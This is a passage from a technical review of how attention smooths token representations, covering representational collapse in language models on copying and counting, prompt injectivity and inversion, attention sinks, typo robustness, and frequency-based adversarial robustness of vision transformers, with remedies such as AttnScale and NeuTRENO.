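The theorem's weak point is its assumption about position. Most current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys so that how well they match depends on the distance between tokens. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that RoPE's influence fades with distance only under particular conditions. They rely instead on simulations of a single untrained layer, in which the last vectors converged at similar input lengths under four treatments of position. They also give a case where convergence fails. If the attention scores are 1, 0, 1, 0, … for one input and 0, 1, 0, 1, … for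 the other, the attention weights differ by a total of 0.92, out of a possible 2, at any input length.

The theorem does not cover a change to an early token. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the mask gives early tokens more influence, because the few tokens right after them have little else to attend to. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, with no residual connections. After two layers, the first token has a weight of 0.75% in the last vector, the 500th has 0.07% and the last has 0.0001%. An early change can therefore reach the last vector through many other tokens and still be a tiny part of it.

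Barbero and colleagues generalise this with a second theorem that bounds the last vector's sensitivity to a token by a sum over all paths from that token to the vector. They hold the attention weights fixed, which leaves out the reweighting term discussed earlier. They suggest that early tokens having more paths partly explains why language models often retrieve facts better from the start of a long text than from the middle. They point to a learned preference for recent tokens to explain why retrieval is also good at the end.

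### Copying and counting in Gemini 1.5

Barbero and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's leading models, on long rows of ones with a single zero. The model was much better at naming the first digit when the zero came first than at naming the last digit when the zero came last. In the second case, it began to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits. It did better when the row alternated ones and zeros, and also when told that the digit was not necessarily a one.

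This is harmful insensitivity, but it doesn't quite match the case the theorem describes. In the main version of the test, the input ended with the question, after the digits. The model also eventually failed on a variant with the digits at the end, although those inputs ended in different digits, which the residual connection should help to separate. The hint worked even though it gave no information about this particular row, which suggests that the zero was still available to the model and that attention had failed to pick it out.

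Measurements inside Gemma 7B, a smaller open model, fit the theorem more closely. Barbero's team compared the last vectors for sequences of 1s whose lengths differed by one digit. At about 50 digits, the difference was near the limit of the number format's precision. The difference shrank more slowly when the digits varied. In a copying task, putting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

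However, the commas could help for two reasons. They break up the repetition, and they change how the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, groups the digits. A string such as "11111" may be one token or several. Barbero's team tried to limit this effect in their experiments.

Barbero's team also tested Gemini 1.5 on counting. They asked it to add up a row of ones, to count the ones in two kinds of sequence, and to count how often a word appears in a sentence. Errors rose quickly with length, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. For longer sequences, the answer was often 100 whatever the true count. Collapse can explain why a model confuses 150 with 151, but not why it so often answers 100. The team suspects that the model estimated the number without counting.

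Softmax also makes counting harder, even when inputs are short and there is no rounding. Without a mask or position codes, attention depends only on the proportions of different tokens. A zero therefore has the same vector in "10" as in "1100" at every layer, and so does a one, although the counts differ. Masks and position codes make the vectors differ, but the model must still learn to recover a count from averages.

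### How newer models do

Newer models still fail at both tasks. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items and recorded the length up to which each gave the exact number more than half the time. The median limit was 50 items, the highest was 627, and Claude Fable 5's was 317. From the earliest group of models to the latest, the median limit rose 1.6-fold, while the length of text that models accept rose about 80-fold. Across the 77 models tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, the median limit was the same.

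Accuracy usually fell from above 80% to below 20% within a short range of lengths. Rounding could cause such a hard limit, but some of the errors suggest another cause. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 wrong answers past its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low, and the last digit stayed correct throughout the tested range. Representational collapse should instead merge neighbouring counts first, which would produce errors in the last digit. This model reasons before it answers, so the errors may arise in its written reasoning. The limit also depended on the choice of symbols. One model counted the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 with section signs.

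*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro copy strings made up of two symbols and lists of measurements. All three failed on a substantial share of inputs well within their length limits, and accuracy on longer inputs often fell far below 50%. In another test, Wen's team repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped some symbols at random. The fewer symbols were flipped, the less often the models copied the string correctly.

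Wen and colleagues offer an explanation other than collapse. They argue that a model copies by finding an earlier passage that resembles its latest output, then outputting the symbol that followed that passage. In a repetitive string, many passages match, so the model can continue from the wrong one. Their fix changes only the position codes, giving each token a row and a column so that a symbol and its copy share a column. One-layer models trained this way copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times their training length.

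This success supports their account but does not rule out collapse, because codes that line up distant tokens also violate the theorem's assumption that position fades with distance. Repetition alone cannot explain the copying failures either, because they also occur on lists of random numbers, where long repeated passages are very rare. In *SepSeq* (2026), Qwen3-30B copied such lists without error up to 256 numbers, but its accuracy was 14% on lists of 257 to 512 numbers, and it failed every time on longer ones.

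*The Position Curse* (2026) reports a related weakness, in locating the last few items of a list.

### A proof that different prompts give different vectors

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that seems opposite to Barbero's. If a standard text-generating transformer starts with random weights, two different prompts have different last vectors with probability one, both before training and after any finite number of gradient steps.

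The proof treats the squared distance between the two last vectors as a function of the model's weights. Every component of the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of volume zero, much as a polynomial that is not zero everywhere has only finitely many roots. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different last vectors. If the prompts first differ before the last position, an attention head that makes the last token attend almost entirely to the differing position achieves this. Random initial weights then give different last vectors with probability one. A gradient step almost never maps a region with positive volume into a set of volume zero, so the result still holds after training.

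The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and gives no minimum distance between the last vectors of different prompts. On a computer, some prompts must share a last vector because there are more possible prompts than vectors. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, while specifying an arbitrary prompt of 4,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 67,900 bits. Most of these prompts would be gibberish, however.

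Nikolaou's team also looked for collisions in practice. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last vectors of about 5 billion pairs of prompts. They counted a distance below one millionth as a collision and found none. The table gives the smallest distance in four of their models.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
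|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The distances between the vectors grow with depth, but in many transformers the vectors also grow longer, so they do not necessarily become easier to tell apart.

In a second search, they took the ten prompts whose last vectors were closest and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model and again finding no collision. But these pairs end in different tokens, and the residual connection helps to keep their vectors distinct. Barbero's difficult pairs are long, repetitive and end in the same token, and a random sample of ordinary text is unlikely to contain them.

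Nikolaou's team then recovered prompts from internal vectors with an algorithm called SIPIT, which uses the vectors at every position in one layer. Starting at the first position, it tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector, adds that token to the text recovered so far and moves to the next position. In a test on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token. It took 28 seconds on average, compared with 65 minutes for trying tokens at random.

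At each step, SIPIT already has all earlier tokens and only has to identify the newest one. It does not recover a long prompt from the last vector alone, a problem Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes a similar distinction between strict mathematical invertibility and being able to find an inversion function in practice.

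### Distinct vectors that still give the same answer

The two theorems are compatible because Nikolaou's is about whether any difference exists and Barbero's is about its size. In the simplified layer above, the last values differ by about $1/n$, which is never zero but approaches zero as $n$ grows.

A model can use a difference between inputs only if rounding doesn't erase it. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding the weights to 4 bits, and the smallest distances grew by 54% to 109%. But rounding the weights leaves the activations, the numbers that pass through the network, in a finer format. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) rounded the activations to 4 bits in Llama-3.1-8B. Near-collisions then occurred at every depth and became much more common in the last third of the layers. At full precision they occurred only in early layers, and only when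 the tolerance was as loose as 0.01.

The difference also has to change the output. A model scores each possible next token by the dot product of the last vector with a learned vector for that token. If the learned vectors for "0" and "1" are a distance of 2 apart and two last vectors are 0.001 apart, the difference between the scores of "0" and "1" can change by at most 0.002. If one token leads by 0.5 on the first input, it also leads on the second, so both inputs get the same answer. This makes the model robust to a typing error, but it is a mistake when the changed token was the only zero in the row.

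Dai and Fan found a gap between stored and usable information in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Below a model's counting limit, a linear probe on an early layer gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time. Past the limit, no layer gave the exact count. The probe's estimate from the earliest layer tested still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the estimate from the last layer fell. So part of the exact information was already lost by the earliest layer tested, and the later layers did not pass on what remained.

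*TIDE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for words. In a LLaMA model with a billion parameters, the vectors for pairs of sentences that differed in one token stayed close together until the last few layers. They then separated, so closeness in the middle layers does not prove that the model fails to distinguish the words.

### Attention parked on the first token

In many language models, most heads give the bulk of their attention to the first token, which is often a start-of-text marker that carries no meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn this pattern because it limits how much information mixes between tokens.

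*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token, which acts as the sink, has much smaller keys and values than other tokens. Because its value vector is small, a head that attends mainly to this token adds almost nothing, and the residual connection passes the other tokens on nearly unchanged. If a head normally gives a changed word 5% of its attention, moving 80% of the head's attention to the sink cuts that share to 1%.

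The 2025 study by Barbero's team extends the earlier bound, a sum over paths, to several heads, again with fixed attention weights. From this bound, the team predicted stronger attention sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and both predictions held. In models with about 120 million parameters, sinks were nearly absent after training on texts of 128 tokens and much more common after training on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention rises with model size.

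| Llama 3.1 model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

To test how far a disturbance spreads, researchers changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare, which kept the number of tokens the same. They ran both versions through Gemma 7B with and without the start marker. Without the marker, attention was much more even, and the change altered the vectors of other tokens far more. In prompts that asked for a sum, removing the marker also brought the token vectors closer to their mean, especially in long prompts.

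Here, as in the four-token example, stronger smoothing goes together with a wider spread of the disturbance.

The experiment is limited because it shows only one word swap in one paragraph and measures internal vectors rather than answers. Removing the marker may also damage the model in other ways. When Barbero's team trained small models with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, about a 130-fold increase in perplexity. If Gemma depends on its marker to a similar degree, the wider spread may partly reflect a model that no longer works properly. Models trained without the marker used whatever token came first as a sink and reached about the same loss as the others, so the marker itself isn't essential.

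By itself, a sink also weakens the effects of harmless and decisive changes equally, so "not" loses as much influence as "best".

### Typing errors and other small edits

Changing one letter often changes several tokens. A typing error can replace one familiar token with several fragments that rarely appeared together in training. The input vectors then differ a lot before attention averages them, so a wrong answer after a typo is not evidence about smoothing. How a word is split also depends on the tokeniser. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that Claude's tokeniser cuts "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini's and Grok's cut it into five.

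Two kinds of control help separate the causes. The first splits the same text into different tokens without changing any letters. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) compares such prompts with prompts that contain keyboard typos. The second replaces one word with another that has the same number of tokens, as in the Shakespeare test. Two edits can change the output by similar amounts while disrupting different parts of the computation, so *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) traces six kinds of text corruption through the layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models.

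Most typo tests measure harmful sensitivity, because the typos don't change the correct answer. The damage depends on the task. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), typos at a rate of 10% barely affected Qwen models when they judged whether one sentence follows from another. On school mathematics problems, a rate of 70% reduced their accuracy from about 40% to 27%. Some of that loss is probably unavoidable, as in the tests that replace words with "AAA".

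*Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and changes in spacing lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models it tested, and that Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open models. These figures are based on the most damaging edit in each group, so they overstate the effect of a typical edit.

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) measured smaller losses on French inputs. At the higher of two intensities, keyboard typos did the most damage, lowering the accuracy of six models by 0.89 to 4.02 points. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones from the same family, but the quality of their probability estimates did not fall any less. Gemma-3-27B lost less accuracy at the higher intensity than at the lower, although it gave the correct answers less probability. A typo affects accuracy only when it changes the top answer, so accuracy does not reflect typos that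 only reduce that answer's margin.

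## Attacks and corruptions on standard vision transformers

Text edits swap whole tokens, but images can be altered by any amount and in any pattern, so researchers can test which patterns a model resists. Vision transformers often withstand fine-grained noise better than convolutional networks do. Some of this difference comes from training. Several teams have attributed it to attention's smoothing, but attention averages away differences between tokens, which are not the same as fine-grained variation between pixels.

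### Disturbing one band of pixel frequency

A Fourier transform writes a picture as a sum of waves. Their pixel frequency runs from 0, for uniform brightness, to $\pi$, for brightness that alternates from one pixel to the next. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, take random noise $\delta$, keep only the waves in a band of width $0.1\pi$ around a frequency $f$, and add the result to the clean picture $x_0$:

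$$x_{\text{noise}} = x_0 + \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(\delta)\odot M_f\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, and the mask $M_f$ sets everything outside the band to zero. Noise at frequencies near 0 gradually brightens and darkens large areas, while noise near $\pi$ looks like fine grain. Measuring accuracy separately for each band shows which noise frequencies a model handles poorly.

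Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) do something similar with attacks in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. They compute an ordinary PGD attack, split the resulting change to the picture into frequencies, and add back only the low or only the high ones. Their low filter keeps 32 by 32 of the 224 by 224 components (2%) and their high filter keeps 192 by 192 (73%), so low-frequency scores are not comparable with high-frequency scores. It is safer to compare models within one band, but the original attack could use all frequencies, so the filter may remove more of the attack on one model than on another.

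### Which bands hurt which models

Park and Kim trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer with the same recipe. They show the results for each frequency band only in a plot, where the ResNet is vulnerable to high-frequency noise and the transformer to low-frequency noise. They also applied the Fourier transform to the models' internal vectors, arranged by image position. Attention almost always weakened the fastest variation between positions relative to the mean, while feed-forward layers and convolutions strengthened it, as did attention in the transformer's first layers. They infer that attention relies on low frequencies and convolution on high ones.

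The next table gives accuracy in percent from Shao's tests. The attack can change each pixel by up to 0.003 of the brightness range, which is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

| Model | Clean | Low part of attack | High part of attack | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 68.1 | 60.7 | 24.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 64.3 | 53.1 | 14.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 64.1 | 62.3 | 23.4 |
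| ViT-B/16-Res | 84.0 | 81.4 | 29.2 | 8.4 |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 31.1 | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 79.0 | 24.4 | 8.1 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 66.3 | 17.1 | 3.2 |

ViT-B/16-Res puts a convolutional network in front of the transformer, T2T-ViT first merges neighbouring patches step by step, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with several features borrowed from transformers. (For ConvNeXt, the last column comes from the main PGD results of Shao and colleagues, because their band-by-band table has figures from a different attack there.)

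The three plain transformers keep 70% to 79% of their accuracy under the high-frequency part, compared with 22% for the ResNet. They do no better than the convolutional networks under the low-frequency part, and ConvNeXt beats them by more than ten points. The convolutional front end raises clean accuracy but lowers accuracy under the high-frequency part from 53.1% to 29.2%. Shao's team concludes that fine features help classification but also make a model easier to attack.

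The ranking does not follow depth, since among these plain transformers of 8, 12 and 24 layers, the 12-layer model is the weakest against high-frequency changes. If smoothing that builds up over layers were the main protection, one would expect a steadier trend, although the models also differ in size.

The advantage also disappears when the disturbance grows. At a budget of 0.01, about two and a half brightness steps, no model scores above 4% under the whole attack. In a separate test, Shao's team added random noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range. ViT-S/16 scored 5.0% and the ResNets scored 6.0% without a denoising network in front.

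Transformers look weaker when the attacker can change frequencies directly. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) treat a picture as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Their attack looks for the smallest change to the magnitudes, phases or pixels that causes a mistake. They compare models at equal image quality because the different attacks have no common limit on the size of a change.

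Pixel changes were the most effective attack on the ResNets, while phase changes were the most effective on the ViTs and on Swin-B, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. When attacks were strong enough to succeed often, the transformers resisted pixel changes at least as well as the ResNets but were more vulnerable to changes in magnitude and phase. This pattern did not hold for very small changes. Kim, Kim and Lee also restricted the phase attack to a single frequency band. Attacking only the highest band worked better than attacking all bands together against ResNet-50, but it was the least effective option against ViT-B.

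The other way to study frequency is to remove part of the image instead of adding to it. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022) tested ViT-B, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on images that contained only low or only high frequencies. ViT-B did better than the ResNets on the low-frequency images and worse on the high-frequency ones, although it had the highest accuracy on unfiltered images. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) likewise found that convolutional networks depend more on high-frequency texture than vision transformers do.

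Bai's team also added single-frequency waves to the images and found that a normally trained ViT-B was "highly sensitive" to high-frequency noise. This seems to contradict Park and Kim, but the two teams probably mean different frequencies by "high". Bai's map shows only the central 63 by 63 components, so its highest frequency in either direction is about $0.28\pi$, while Park and Kim's bands run up to $\pi$. A transformer could be vulnerable to waves a few pixels long and still resist noise that varies from one pixel to the next.

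### How much of the difference comes from training

Shao's team used public models, each tuned by its own designers, because a shared training recipe might favour some architectures. The three plain ViTs in the table were trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million pictures, while the ResNet was trained only on the standard ImageNet set.

Extra data and size do not explain the whole robustness gap between vision transformers and ResNets. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.001, DeiT-S/16, which has 22 million parameters and used no extra training data, scored 48.9%, while a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters scored 28.2%. Another ResNet-50, trained on 940 million extra images, scored 24.7%.

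However, robustness also depends heavily on how a model is trained. One of Shao's ViT-B/16 models was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, it scored 59.8% at the 0.001 budget, compared with 39.8% for the normal ViT-B/16 and 13.2% for the ResNet. The change in training raised robust accuracy by 20 points with the same architecture, while the gap between the normal ViT and the ResNet was 27 points.

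Studies that trained convolutional networks and transformers with the same recipe give mixed results. Kim, Kim and Lee cite one by Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), which found similar adversarial robustness in the two. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) trained ViT-S and ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a series of augmentation methods, which alter the training pictures to make a model less dependent on their details. Many of the ViT-S models were more accurate than the ResNet-50 models on the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C, despite lower accuracy on clean pictures. Park and Kim's band test also used one recipe, but they matched their models by speed, and a ResNet-50 has more than four times as many parameters as the smallest standard ViT.

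Attention doesn't guarantee robustness either. Park and Kim found that attention in Swin also weakens fast variation between positions, yet Shao's Swin-S scored 7.9% under AutoAttack at the 0.001 budget, below the ResNet's 13.2%. Under plain PGD, Swin-S scored 40.0% and the ResNet 28.2%, so a conclusion from one attack may not hold for another.

Training can change which attack works best on a transformer. Kim, Kim and Lee found that the pixel attack was most effective against a version of DeiT-S trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, as it was against a ResNet. The phase attack was more effective against DeiT-S trained without imitation, as it was against the other transformers.

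Park and Kim link resistance to fine noise with a preference for shape over texture. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) gives a reason to be careful with such explanations. Training networks on edge pictures increased their reliance on shape more than training on restyled pictures did, but corruption robustness seemed to benefit most from variation in style. Shape preference and robustness had risen together in earlier work because one kind of training produced both. Token smoothing could likewise be a by-product of training that makes a network robust, rather than a cause of the robustness.

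### Training on high-frequency perturbations

Bai and colleagues found that teaching transformers to use fine detail made them less fragile. This is the opposite of what we would expect if transformers resist fine noise because they ignore fine detail. For the first 200 of 300 training epochs, they trained ViT-B on each image together with a copy attacked with a budget of 2/255. They ran separate versions with low-frequency, high-frequency and unrestricted attacks.

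| Training of ViT-B | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal | 82.0% |
| With low-frequency attacks | 81.9% |
| With high-frequency attacks | 83.0% |
| With unrestricted attacks | 83.2% |

The model trained on high-frequency attacks became better at recognising pictures that contained only high frequencies. The unrestricted version, which Bai's team adopted as its method, also became less sensitive to added noise, especially at the higher frequencies of the team's map. A transformer can therefore learn both to use fine detail and to resist disturbances to it. Adding a convolutional front end, as in Shao's comparison, gives a model fine features but doesn't teach it which ones an attacker can exploit.

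The unrestricted method lowered ViT-B's mean corruption error by 9%, from 46.4 to 42.2, but the clean error also fell by 7%, so much of the gain may come from a better classifier. Swin-B's corruption error also fell by 9%, from 51.7 to 46.9, while its clean error fell by only 3%.

According to *FastDINOv2* (2025), adding random noise to training images protects a model against high-frequency corruptions but often makes it worse on medium-frequency ones such as motion blur.

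### Tests on newer image encoders

Most recent work is on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Many of them encode the pictures with CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions.

The evidence from attacks doesn't fit well with a simple division between low-frequency transformers and high-frequency convolutional networks. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) computed which pixel changes would most increase the classification error of four CLIP transformers. Between 89% and 95% of the squared size of these changes lay in the middle and high frequencies. This doesn't by itself show a particular weakness to fine noise, because most of a picture's frequency components are in those bands too. A low band that covered a quarter of the range in each direction would contain only 6% of them. The percentages also describe the direction of an attack and don't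 measure accuracy for each band.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) added random low-frequency, high-frequency or full-spectrum noise, with budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. Answers flipped about half the time in every band. Where the answer stayed the same, stronger noise still reduced the margin. In *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026), by contrast, high-frequency disturbances caused the least drift in three of four runs. The proposed explanation is that attention between text and image puts only 3–5% of its weight on the highest band. The software had swapped the labels for low-band and high-band noise, so the analysis used the measured frequencies.

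*The Shape of Events* (2026) repeated Park and Kim's noise test with a classifier trained by distillation from event data, a method meant to make it rely on edges. Noise around $0.95\pi$ lowered its accuracy by 12.2 points and the baseline's by 29.6.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examined a CLIP model after fine-tuning on attacked images and found two changes near the input. The filters that turn patches into vectors let through less high-frequency content, so the model removed fine noise before the tokens exchanged any information. The early attention patterns also came to depend little on the image, with an average similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in the standard model. These figures compare attention patterns and do not directly measure how similar the tokens are.

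Fixed attention patterns could still make a model steadier, because they largely remove the reweighting effect discussed earlier.

### Low sensitivity to single tokens

In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) disturb individual tokens at random, rather than the whole picture as frequency tests do, and measure how the output changes. This lets them use the same measure for images and text. They report that transformers were less sensitive than convolutional networks, recurrent networks (LSTMs) and two other designs. Lower sensitivity went together with better robustness, and when they deliberately lowered it, transformers became more robust still.

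The intervention is better evidence than the correlation, but sensitivity and robustness overlap by definition. A model that rarely changes its answer when one patch is noisy is already robust to noise in one patch. Low sensitivity also does not require oversmoothing, since a single layer of equal averaging produces it.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) gives theoretical support for the bias itself. It considers functions that give a yes-or-no answer to a string of bits, and proves that, for long enough strings, a transformer with random weights almost surely has some input for which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. In experiments, the bias persisted after training. Taken literally, however, the theory predicts that transformers cannot learn to output the first bit, but they do learn this at practical lengths.

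A preference for low sensitivity can also do harm. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) trained transformers on noisy bit strings whose labels came from applying a rule to the clean strings. The best predictor of a label from a noisy string is often less sensitive than the true rule, so transformers tended to learn the wrong function. LSTMs also failed, but because they overfit the training data.

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied how strongly fine-tuned CLIP models preferred simple functions, a property related to low sensitivity. Adding some preference for simplicity helped two ResNets classify corrupted images. The vision transformer did best with a weaker preference than the ResNets, at a setting of 1.0 compared with 0.8.

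Robustness may also depend on how flat the loss is around the trained weights, or how little it rises when the weights change slightly. Hahn and Rofin's result on parity links highly sensitive functions to very steep minima, and Vasudeva's team links low sensitivity to flatter ones. Park and Kim measured a flatter loss for a ViT than for a ResNet. In Shao's AutoAttack test, the most robust model was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours flat regions. These results come from different models and tasks, so flatness is only a rival hypothesis, but it would explain much of the evidence without token smoothing.

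### What a direct test would measure

With patches 16 pixels wide, the fastest possible variation between neighbouring tokens alternates from patch to patch and repeats every 32 pixels. Its pixel frequency is $\pi/16$, or about $0.06\pi$, which falls in the lowest of Park and Kim's bands. Faster waves vary inside each patch, so the map from pixels to vectors processes them before the low-pass filter that Wang and colleagues analyse acts.

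Averaging tokens weakens only what differs between patches. It preserves a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, which is the same in every patch, but weakens random grain of the same frequency. It also weakens a slow brightness wave that repeats every 32 pixels. Token smoothing therefore gives no clear reason why a transformer should resist fine noise better than slow noise. The patch filters and the training method are more direct explanations.

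One could separate these causes by comparing noise that repeats the same small tile in every patch with noise of equal strength that gives each patch its own tile. Averaging across patches can protect only against the second kind. The test would need many models with the same architecture, training recipe and final readout but different amounts of smoothing. One would then correlate token similarity in the late layers with the difference in robust accuracy between the two kinds of noise, and check whether clean accuracy or margins explain the result.

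Shao's, Bai's and Kim's teams compared accuracy under different disturbances without relating it to token similarity. Park and Kim measured both the variation between positions and the robustness to noise, but they compared whole architectures that differ in many other ways. In their most controlled experiment, they changed only the size of the window that each token attends to in a ViT on CIFAR-100. Windows of 5 by 5 and 3 by 3 tokens gave similar errors on clean images, but the model with the larger window was significantly more robust to corruptions. This fits the idea that averaging over more tokens removes more noise. However, a larger window also gives each token access to more of the picture, which could have improved robustness on its own.

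## Experiments with attention layers that keep more detail

Several teams have changed one step of the attention layer so that it keeps more of the differences between tokens, then retrained an otherwise identical model. These experiments come closer to isolating the effect of smoothing than comparisons between whole architectures do. The changed models usually classify clean images slightly better. They also do better on disturbed inputs, but most of these gains are small, and reduced smoothing may not be the cause.

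### Amplifying the differences between tokens

Wang and colleagues followed their proof that attention is a low-pass filter with two remedies. AttnScale splits the attention matrix into equal averaging and a remainder, then multiplies the remainder by a learned factor:

$$\hat A = \tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top + (1+\omega)\left(A - \tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right)$$

Each head in each layer has its own $\omega$, which starts at 0, so training begins from ordinary attention. The change keeps the shared part's eigenvalue at 1 and multiplies all the others by $1+\omega$.

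In the earlier two-token example, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the remainder is $\pm 0.25$. Setting $\omega = 1$ gives weights of 1 and 0, so the tokens no longer mix. With $\omega = 2$ the weights are 1.25 and $-0.25$, which turns $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$ into $(5,-1)$ and $(-1,5)$. The outputs are no longer averages of the inputs, so the layer can also enlarge a disturbance. Raising the first coordinate of the first token by 0.4 raises the same coordinate of its output by 0.5.

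FeatScale leaves the attention weights alone and rescales the output $Z$ of the attention step. It multiplies the mean over tokens and the high-frequency component by separate learned factors in each channel $c$:

$$Z'_{ic} = (1+s_c)\,\bar Z_c + (1+t_c)\,(Z_{ic} - \bar Z_c)$$

Here $\bar Z_c$ is the mean of channel $c$ over all tokens. Nothing limits $\omega$ or $t_c$, so training can raise the gain above one whenever this improves accuracy on the training images.

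In the main experiments, on clean ImageNet images, AttnScale raised the accuracy of a 12-layer DeiT-Small from 79.8% to 80.7%, and FeatScale raised it to 80.9%. Each method added 0.6 points on CaiT-S, a 24-layer vision transformer. On Swin-S, AttnScale added 0.4 points and FeatScale added 0.5.

The remedies helped less on the deeper, 24-layer DeiT-Small, where they raised accuracy from 80.5% to 81.1% and 81.3%. They should have helped more if they worked by preventing smoothing that builds up with depth. Wang's team also list a reported accuracy of 81.0% for the unmodified 24-layer model, which would reduce the gains to 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points. A training loss by Gong and colleagues that penalises similar patches reached 82.2%.

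### Feeding the first layer's values back in

NeuTRENO tries to restore lost detail instead of amplifying what remains. Nguyen, Nguyen and Baraniuk (2023), in *Mitigating Over-smoothing in Transformers via Regularized Nonlocal Functionals*, describe attention as a step of gradient descent on an energy. The energy adds up the squared differences between tokens, weighted by how similar the tokens are, so lowering it smooths them. To counteract this, they add a second term, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|U - V^0\|^2$, which penalises distance from the value vectors $V^0$ of the first layer. A gradient step on both terms gives

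$$U^\ell = A V^\ell + \lambda\,(V^0 - V^\ell)$$

where $V^\ell$ holds the current layer's values, and $\lambda$ now includes the step size. The derivation needs symmetric similarities, so it requires identical queries and keys, and the team restores the separate queries afterwards. As a check, they measured the energy in a trained DeiT and found that it fell with depth.

On clean ImageNet, NeuTRENO raised the accuracy of DeiT-Tiny from 72.17% to 73.01%. Adding the term to a trained model and fine-tuning for a third of the usual number of epochs gave 72.63%, and combining NeuTRENO with FeatScale gave 73.23%. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, NeuTRENO lowered perplexity from 34.29 to 33.70.

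PIDformer, by Nguyen and colleagues, adds the other two parts of a PID controller. With the error $e^\ell = \beta V^0 - V^\ell$, the layer computes

$$U^\ell = AV^\ell + \lambda_P e^\ell + \lambda_I \sum_{m=1}^{\ell} e^m + \lambda_D\,(e^\ell - e^{\ell-1})$$

The derivative term, scaled by $\lambda_D$, depends on the change in the error since the previous layer. With $\beta = 1$ and only the proportional term, the method is NeuTRENO.

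For ImageNet, the team combined the earlier values $\lambda_P = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$ with $\lambda_I = 0.5$ and $\lambda_D = 0.05$. With so small a $\beta$, the proportional term is $0.08\,V^0 - 0.8\,V^\ell$, so it subtracts the current values ten times as strongly as it returns the first layer's. Without the small $V^0$ term, the layer multiplies the shared part by $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, and a pattern of differences with attention eigenvalue 0.1 by $-0.7$. It therefore strengthens those differences relative to the mean mostly by suppressing the mean, much as a negative value eigenvalue does in Dovonon's analysis. (The final formula in the PIDformer paper omits $\beta$, which would make the returned signal ten times stronger, so the description doesn't settle which version the experiments used.)

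### Smoothing the residue and adding it back

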